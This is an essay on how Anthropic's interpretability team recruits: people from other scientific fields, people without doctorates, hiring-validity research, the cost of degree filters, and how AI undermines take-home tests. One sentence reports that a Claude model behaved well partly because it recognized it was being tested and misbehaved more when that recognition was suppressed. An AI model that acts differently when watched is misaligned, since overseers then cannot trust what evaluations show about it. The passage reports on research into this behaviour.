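This advice is consistent with hiring people who never went to university. Suppose 100 people skip university to teach themselves research, and five of them become excellent at it. Olah hears from all 100 beforehand, when neither he nor they can tell who the five will be, so he is right to discourage nearly all of them. A hiring manager meets the five afterwards, can read their work, and would be foolish to turn them away for lacking a degree. The employer loses nothing when the other 95 fail, so a lab's willingness to hire people without degrees is not advice to skip university.

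## What the hires and the research on selection show

Anthropic's hires show which kinds of outsider get jobs there. A convenient sample is the author list of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), a well-known paper by the interpretability team. The team traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at particular answers. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model internally represented "Texas" before producing "Austin". It answered "Sacramento" when they replaced its representation of Texas with that of California.

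The paper has 27 authors. At least five hold PhDs, and at least one, Olah, has no degree. The true numbers may be higher, because professional biographies often leave out education.

### Scientists from other fields

Four of those five doctorates are in subjects other than AI. Adam Jermyn studied physics at Caltech and then earned his doctorate in astronomy at Cambridge, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Adam Jermyn, PhD*. From 2019 to 2022 he built computational tools for studying how stars evolve, and then he worked independently on interpretability. The Simons Foundation's *Adam Jermyn, Ph.D* describes him at that stage. By the time he joined Anthropic, he had both things Olah asked for in 2023, a scientific career and some real engagement with the field.

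Joshua Batson has a PhD in mathematics from MIT and spent seven years in computational biology. In *Inside the Mind of an AI Model* (2025), an episode of the podcast *What's Your Problem?*, he described how Claude adds 36 and 59. One part of the model computes that the answer ends in 5 while other parts estimate its rough size, yet Claude explains that it carried the one, the method taught in school. Batson said the research felt like biology because the researchers were experimenting on a messy system that nobody had designed piece by piece. His earlier career evidently gave him a way to think about the problem.

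Jack Lindsey did his PhD in theoretical neuroscience at Columbia and now leads Anthropic's "model psych" team, which studies things like personality and self-awareness in models. Among other things, the team is concerned with whether a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test. Researchers found the internal activity that represented this recognition in an earlier Claude model, and when they switched it off, the model misbehaved more.

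Habits of thought carry over from neuroscience to interpretability better than methods do. In *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey* (2026), Lindsey's father, who hosts the podcast, asked him how studying animal brains qualified him for this work. "I'm not sure it does," he replied. He added that both jobs involve asking how large numbers of simple connected units can together produce complicated behavior. But he had left neuroscience partly because the data were too hard to collect, whereas in a language model he can record every unit all the time.

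Trenton Bricken has a PhD in systems biology from Harvard and designed his own undergraduate major at Duke. He has since moved to Anthropic's Alignment Science team, where, according to The Transmitter's *Trenton Bricken*, he works on getting Claude to audit models for misalignment automatically.

The fifth doctorate, Wes Gurnee's, is conventional. He worked under Nanda in the MATS program, finished a PhD on interpretability at MIT, and then joined the team, according to MATS's *Wes Gurnee*. His PhD was both a credential and several years of demonstrated work in the field.

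Anthropic has hired scientists from other fields since its beginning. Olah wrote in a 2023 recruiting thread that three of the company's seven founders had PhDs in physics. After leaving Anthropic, Yao still called it one of the best places for physicists to start in AI (*My infant year as an AI researcher*, 2025). Yao compared the study of large models to the study of gases before anyone had a good theory of them. Experimenters found regularities, such as Boyle's law relating a gas's pressure to its volume, that helped engineers build better engines.

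### People without PhDs

Emmanuel Ameisen has graduate degrees in artificial intelligence, computer engineering and management, but O'Reilly's *Emmanuel Ameisen* lists no doctorate. He was a senior machine learning engineer at the payments company Stripe before joining Anthropic, where he first trained Claude to program better. In Latent Space's *The Utility of Interpretability*, he said he had followed interpretability research as a reader, then switched teams because it fascinated him and the models were becoming more capable. He later led the effort to trace models' reasoning. His colleagues could judge him by his work inside the company, which they couldn't do with an outside applicant.

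Catherine Olsson studied computer science and brain science at MIT, then left a PhD in computational neuroscience with a master's degree. She told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *PhD or programming?*, that she found the doctorate solitary and slow. After working as an engineer at OpenAI and Google Brain, she joined Anthropic and was first author of its 2022 paper on induction heads, components that help a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

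Nelson Elhage came from software engineering. He worked on Ksplice, a system for updating the Linux kernel without restarting the computer, and was a founding member of the Stripe project behind Sorbet, a tool that checks programs for errors. At Anthropic he was first author of a 2022 paper on superposition, and he now works on pre-training. His website lists a lot of software but no degree, though he may have one.

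Nanda also belongs in this group. In 2025, when he was 26 and had been in the field for about four years, 80,000 Hours credited him with foundational results.

Olah is the only one of these people known to have no degree, so there is almost no evidence here about people who never finished university. The record does show that astronomers and biologists can do the job, and that engineers without doctorates can lead it.

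### The people missing from the record

Even for the first two groups, success stories are weak evidence about a hiring policy. Applicants Anthropic rejected don't appear on its papers, and people who did badly in the job rarely write about it. Learning whether a doctorate helps would require knowing how many people with and without one applied, how many from each group were hired, and how well they did the job.

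Comparing the people on the team wouldn't show whether a PhD matters. If the team was more skeptical of applicants without PhDs and took only the most impressive, its engineers would do as well as its scientists, or better, because they had met a higher standard. An observer might wrongly conclude that the PhD made no difference.

Psychologists who study hiring face the same problem, which they call range restriction. If a firm hires only the people with the highest test scores, everyone it can observe at work scored similarly, and the test will seem to predict very little. Researchers have to estimate how well it would have predicted performance among all applicants, and in 2022 a large dispute arose over how to do this.

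### Which selection methods predict performance

The usual measure of a selection method is its predictive validity, the correlation between applicants' scores and their later performance. Zero means the scores are useless and one means they predict perfectly. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published an influential summary of the research, in which work samples, tests where applicants perform part of the job, had the highest validity.

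Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, compare those estimates with their own from a re-analysis published the year before. The last column of the table gives the low end of their range, which they would expect a method to fall below in only about one setting in ten.

| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Low end in 2022 |
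|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

Most of the estimates fell because earlier researchers had corrected too much for range restriction. They took their corrections from studies that tested real applicants and followed the ones who were hired. But about 80% of the studies had tested existing employees, whom firms had usually chosen by some other method, so their scores varied almost as widely as applicants' scores. Applying the large correction to those studies inflated the results.

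Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation Against Correcting*, replied that range restriction can matter in studies of existing employees too. Sackett and colleagues accept that it can, if the firm had hired no more than about one applicant in ten using a method that correlates above 0.70 with the one being studied. They think such cases are rare in the published research, but they might not be rare at a famous AI laboratory. Such a laboratory could easily underrate its work test if it checked the test against the performance of its own staff. Other critics object that the re-analysis does not account for job complexity, which matters especially for research jobs.

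Even a good method leaves plenty of room for mistakes. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a validity of 0.33 means that someone in the top half on the test has about a 61% chance of being in the top half on the job, compared with 50% for a coin toss. For a structured interview, in which every candidate answers the same questions and is scored the same way, the chance is about 64%. Firms do better by combining methods, and this matters more than which single method comes first.

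The table has no row for degrees. Schmidt and Hunter put the validity of years of education at only 0.10, but that is a poor guide to the value of a PhD, because people in the same job tend to have similar amounts of schooling and the measure counts all education, not just supervised research. The figure for years of experience is also low, so length of service is a poor guide to how good someone is. That is a warning for Anthropic too, since it asks engineers for five to ten years of building software.

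Most of the strongest selection methods are specific to the job, which favors judging applicants' work over looking for general signs of talent. But Sackett and colleagues point out that work samples and knowledge tests don't suit applicants who will learn the necessary skills after being hired. An astronomer might fail a test on sparse autoencoders and still be excellent at the work a year later. A team that recruits from other fields needs a task that tests programming or scientific reasoning without assuming much knowledge of interpretability.

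Work tests aren't automatically fairer, either. In the studies behind the re-analysis, the average scores of Black and white people differed by 0.67 standard deviations on work samples but by 0.23 on structured interviews.

These results come from ordinary jobs, and they carry over to research only roughly. Most of the studies measured overall job performance. In research, a few unusual discoveries may matter more than years of steady competence, and they can take years to recognize. A short test also shows what people can do when they try their hardest, whereas a job depends on what they normally do. Structured methods will probably still beat casual conversation when a laboratory hires researchers, but the exact figures may not hold.

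### What a degree filter costs

An invented example shows why employers still use degrees even if they trust work tests more than degrees. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 50 of them can do the job. A work test passes 80% of those 50 and 10% of the others. If everyone takes it, 40 people who can do the job and 95 who can't will pass, so fewer than a third of the 135 who pass can do the job.

Now suppose the employer first rejects everyone without a particular degree, which 60% of the able applicants and 30% of the others have. Only 315 people take the test, and the employer ends up with 24 able people among about 52.

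| Process | Tests to mark | People remaining | Able people among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work test | 1,000 | 135 | 40 (30%) |
| Degree filter, then one test | 315 | about 52 | 24 (46%) |
| Two work tests | 1,135 | about 42 | 32 (77%) |
| Degree filter, then two tests | about 368 | about 22 | about 19 (87%) |

The odds that an applicant is able start at 1 to 19. Able people are twice as likely as the others to have the degree (60% against 30%), so filtering on it doubles those odds. They are eight times as likely to pass the test (80% against 10%), so each test multiplies the odds by eight. The degree is much weaker evidence, but it takes almost no effort to check.

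Compared with giving everyone a single test, the filter saves 685 tests but turns away 16 able people. If each test takes an hour to mark, the employer saves about 43 hours for every able person it turns away. The second test is much more worthwhile because it adds only 135 hours and removes nine-tenths of the remaining unsuitable applicants, though it also rejects eight able ones.

Olah's team hired ten people in 2023. An employer with that many vacancies would have enough able candidates under any of these schemes, which makes the last row of the table look very attractive. The case against the filter is stronger if able people differ greatly from one another. The filter excludes 40% of the able applicants, so it has a 40% chance of excluding the best one, unless the very best researchers are more likely than other able people to hold the degree. Losing that person could hurt a small research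 team more than several hundred hours of marking would.

The example overstates how much the second test helps because it treats the two tests as independent. Two similar programming tasks would tend to pass the same unsuitable applicants. A structured interview about the applicant's own research would probably be a better second stage because it gives the employer a different kind of evidence.

### Portfolios and work tests when AI does the work

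Portfolios used to be hard to fake because they took so much work. In 2018 Daniel Ziegler, who had left a machine learning PhD at Stanford, told Wiblin and Harris how he got a job at OpenAI. He spent six weeks preparing, reading one or two papers a day from a list of 50 and reproducing a handful of them, sometimes programming for 12 hours a day. A replication like that showed persistence as well as skill. An AI agent can now do much of the same work with little effort from the applicant.

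Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. An employer that works this way can hardly treat working code as proof that the applicant wrote it, and has less reason to care whether they did. It needs to know whether the applicant can choose a worthwhile question, notice when a result is wrong, and decide what to try next.

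The evidence can lose its value quickly, as Anthropic found with one of its own tests. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, by Tristan Hume (January 2026), describes a take-home test for performance engineers, who make AI models run faster on specialized chips. Candidates had four hours to speed up a slow program for a simulated chip. Hume designed the test to require no knowledge of deep learning. More than 1,000 people completed it, and dozens of them now work at Anthropic.

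The test was particularly useful for candidates with little experience on paper. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate study, and Hume says their results gave the company the confidence to hire them. This is the best evidence that a work test has changed whom Anthropic hires, though it concerns a different team and these engineers had been to university. Hume also says the test predicted job performance, and cites the top early scorer, who soon fixed a bug that was blocking a launch. Anthropic hasn't published a comparison of all scores with later performance.

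By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have done better by giving Claude the whole task. Claude Opus 4 beat almost all of them within the time limit. Hume therefore changed the test to start where that model began to struggle, and cut the time to two hours. A few months later, Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human score in those two hours.

Anthropic requires candidates to do take-home tests without AI unless it tells them otherwise. This test allowed AI from the start, and Hume didn't want to ban it afterwards, because a ban would be hard to enforce and engineers use AI in the job. He considered requiring candidates to do much better than Claude alone, but Claude works so fast that people trying to direct it might spend the two hours falling behind. His first replacement was based on a difficult problem from his own work, and Claude solved that too. He finally used a set of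 strange programming puzzles with very few permitted instructions, unlike anything the model was likely to have seen in training.

The new test worked at first, and its scores matched the quality of candidates' previous work. But it no longer looks much like the job, which Hume regretted, writing that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have." The research on work tests also supports it less, because that research favors tasks that closely resemble the job. A set of unfamiliar puzzles is closer to a test of general ability, which has predicted performance somewhat less well. Anthropic has built much stronger models since January, so even this version may no longer work.

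Employers may find it a little easier in interpretability to check whether applicants did their own thinking, because a research write-up contains many choices that an interviewer can ask about, such as why the applicant picked a particular comparison and which result would have changed their mind. Someone who let an AI system do the thinking will often struggle to answer. A live discussion can therefore show who had the ideas, which a write-up alone can't, but it takes up the assessor's time that take-home tests were meant to save.

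Work that other people have relied on for years is also harder to fake. Mozilla uses the code-search tool that Elhage built as a personal project, and its engineers would have noticed if it didn't work. A newcomer hasn't had time to build such a record. If employers come to distrust recent portfolios, an astronomer can still point to a doctorate, but an applicant with no degree may have nothing else to show.
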